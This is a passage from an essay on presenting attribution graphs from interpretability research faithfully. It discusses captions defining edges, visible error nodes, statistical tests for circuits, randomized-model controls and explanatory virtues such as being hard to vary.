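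This method needs many cases to compare, and a network diagram usually covers one. A newspaper that charts payments to legislators could still print the votes of similar legislators who received none. For an attribution graph, the nearest equivalent is a second prompt that differs in one respect, like the pair about Michael Jordan and the unknown Michael Batkin.

### What simplifying costs

Leaving things out can help readers too, but it makes a picture less faithful to what it depicts. Huey, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual explanations prioritize functional properties at the expense of visual fidelity*, showed 50 people videos of six simple machines built from gears, levers or pulleys. In each machine, some parts turned on a light bulb and others did nothing. The participants drew three of the machines to explain how to work them and three to show what they looked like. In the explanatory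 drawings, they used more of their strokes on the parts that worked the light and drew the mechanical parts larger.

Other people then used the drawings for three tasks.

| Task | Correct with explanatory drawings | Correct with drawings of appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whether to push, pull or rotate | 42.5% | 26.1% |
| Find the part to act on | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Pick out the machine from six photographs | 65.4% | 81.5% |

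The explanatory drawings helped people see what to do but made it harder to tell which machine was shown. Although the drawings emphasized the right part, they didn't help people find it more often. Huey and colleagues suggest that the amateurs who drew them may have left out too much of the surroundings for viewers to find the part.

A simplified attribution graph is also an explanatory drawing and may have a similar drawback. The "Aunt Sally" graph, for example, could give a reader a clear idea of a mechanism but no way to tell whether the model looks for the earlier "Aunt" or just copies the latest name.

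### What to print with the graph

The simplest addition is a statement of what an edge means. A caption for the acronym drawing could read, "An arrow shows what one group of features added to the next, on this prompt, in a stand-in for the model with attention held fixed." That would discourage readers from treating the arrows as correlations or assuming the answer depends on every box. *circuit-tracer* already defines its edges, but in the documentation, while the Los Angeles Times color-coded the connections in its Calderon map.

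The rule could also cover how several inputs combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes AND, OR and ADDER links. An AND needs both inputs, an OR needs only one, as when either of two burners can cook the meat alone, and in an ADDER each input supplies part of the result. Researchers can tell them apart by disrupting one input in a run that works and restoring one in a run that doesn't. With an OR, disrupting one input changes nothing, but restoring one is enough to produce the result. With an AND, disrupting one input prevents the result, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A small "or" where two arrows meet would show readers that the outcome needs only one of them.

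Keeping error nodes visible would also keep readers from thinking that a path starts at the first labelled box. In the example of the disguised request for a password-searching program, a gray box marked "unexplained" under the refusal features would show that the refusal had unidentified earlier causes. A drawing doesn't need hundreds of these boxes, because error nodes can be merged. *DifFRACT* merges those at different positions in the image or text, which helps cut the median graph for an image feature from about 1.4 million edges to 273,000. Pruning then reduces it to about 16,000. The paper reports the counts at each stage, so readers can see how much the graph has been reduced.

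Even a reader who knows that something is missing may assume that what remains is the main explanation. A score for the graph as drawn would help, and the researchers who grouped features by their responses to test prompts reported scores for their simplified graphs. More often, the published scores describe a larger graph than the one readers see. Der and colleagues, for example, scored unpruned graphs of 300 conversations. Both completeness and replacement scores rose as the conversations got longer, and they haven't established why, so a higher score on a longer conversation may not mean a better explanation. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, proposes a measure like the "variance explained" used in regression, but notes that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation of a circuit is complete.

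Marking which parts of a graph have been tested helps readers judge claims of counterfactual dependence. Ameisen and colleagues do this well in some of their drawings. After an intervention, they show each box's activity as a fraction of its original level and outline in orange the boxes where they expected an effect, so readers can see failed predictions as well as successful ones. *EDGE* (2026), which studies how one error leads to another in systems of several AI agents, goes further by keeping separate graphs for correlations, possible causes and links confirmed by intervention. The explanatory graph includes only the confirmed links.

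Researchers usually alter a whole box, which tests all the routes out of it at once rather than a single arrow. Drawing tested arrows as solid lines and untested ones as dashed lines could therefore itself invite over-reading. The mark should go on the box instead, with a note of what the researchers did to it, such as "reversed" or "set to zero".

Finally, researchers could print rival graphs, since several explanations may fit one network equally well. This would discourage readers from treating one diagram as the only account of how a model works. Ameisen and colleagues link to two graphs of the prompt about Copenhagen, one for each type of transcoder. The average path from prompt to answer has 2.3 steps in one and 3.7 in the other, so a reader who sees both is unlikely to take either number as the number of steps in the model. The researchers didn't show that these two graphs fit equally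 well, and a pair known to do so would make the point better.

### Statistical tests for circuits

A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers hold responsible for some behavior, such as GPT-2's continuing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes three strict tests of such claims and two more flexible ones.

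| Test | What researchers compare | What a good circuit would show |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (strict) | The circuit and the whole model on each input | Each does better about half the time |
| Independence (strict) | The whole model and the model without the circuit | Their scores are unrelated |
| Minimality (strict) | Removing one of the circuit's edges and removing a random edge added for the test | The circuit's own edges matter more |
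| Sufficiency (flexible) | The circuit and random circuits | The circuit behaves more like the model |
| Partial necessity (flexible) | Removing the circuit and removing random circuits | Removing the circuit does more damage |

Researchers tried the tests on six circuits. The two that people had built into models by hand behaved as they should. Of the four discovered in trained models, one passed two of the strict tests and another passed the minimality test. In two of the four, removing a fifth of the edges made little difference. These results count against treating the discovered circuits as complete and exact, but readers can still take them seriously because they did far better than random ones.

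Passing even a strict test doesn't prove that a circuit is ideal. The researchers assume that it is and look for evidence against it, so a circuit can pass because they tried too few inputs. Testing many edges creates the opposite problem, because some can seem to matter by chance. With the usual 5% threshold, a search through 1,000 irrelevant neurons would turn up about 50 that seem to matter. Shi and colleagues correct for this in their minimality test by requiring stronger evidence as the number of edges grows.

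None of these tests checks whether a circuit is particular to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined six tasks in five models. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs, the same parts turned up for most examples of a task. But with one of their two circuit-finding methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A diagram of an addition circuit might therefore look like an explanation of addition while mostly showing parts that the model also uses for other tasks.

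Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but typically only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit were among those that recurred across the task. This is a reason not to infer a general rule from one graph. The two methods also identified different parts as important. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined parts, whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

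Another useful check is whether a method also finds structure where there should be none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this check to probes. Probes for sentiment in the language model BERT did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones and trained new probes, they couldn't statistically distinguish the two sets of results at any layer. For attribution graphs, researchers could give people a graph of a randomized model and ask them to group and label its nodes. If the resulting story were as convincing as the one told about the real model's graph, that kind of story would be poor evidence about the real model.

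### Explanatory virtues

A graph may pass its tests and still be a bad explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with two groups of researchers who gave apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. They propose choosing between such explanations by using virtues from the philosophy of science. The most important are simplicity, fruitfulness (success in predicting new observations) and being hard to vary.

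An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it only make it worse. The researchers define this with a score:

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Accuracy here is the probability that an explanation gives to what researchers observed. Suppose an explanation gives the observations a probability of 1/8, and a patch to it raises this to 1/2 but takes four more bits to describe. The base-2 logarithm of the probability rises by only 2, which is less than the four added bits, so the original explanation scores better. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves its score.

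The doubling rule from the addition experiment shows why this matters. Someone could have kept it despite the answer of 91 by adding "except when the digit is 6". The rule would then fit both answers, but it would be more complicated, and there is no independent reason to believe the exception.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit explanations are good at making claims that experiments could refute, but bad at explaining several behaviors with the same parts and at appealing to general laws. These weaknesses match the limits of a graph made for one prompt. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), distinguishes between giving the same outputs as a model and following the same steps. Attribution graphs match the model's outputs by construction, so a caption that mentions only this match would make a graph sound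 better supported than it is.

The virtues help researchers choose between explanations more than they help readers looking at a single one. They can also conflict, as when a more accurate account is less simple, and the researchers acknowledge that their field has no settled measure of simplicity. Until it has one, people who prefer simple explanations could end up favoring the tidy drawings that readers already find too convincing.

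### Too many caveats

All this information could make a diagram unreadable. The matched charts slowed people down on the questions about causes, from 131 seconds with a single chart to 232 seconds, and some participants felt that the extra charts could "muddy the waters". A reader in a hurry might skip a crowded diagram, or look at the boxes and ignore the notes.

But some additions take less space than others. Anthropic needed only one word to say that its graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The edge rule and a score fit into a two-sentence caption, and one gray box can represent the errors. Rival graphs and statistical test results can go in the interactive version for readers who want them.

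Someone who sees a screenshot in a magazine can't use the interactive version, so the image itself should include the edge rule, the score and the gray box. It is unknown whether these additions would change what readers conclude. Researchers could find out by showing people the acronym drawing with and without each addition and asking which of the six claims they accept. They should also check whether the additions make people distrust every arrow, including the ones that interventions support.
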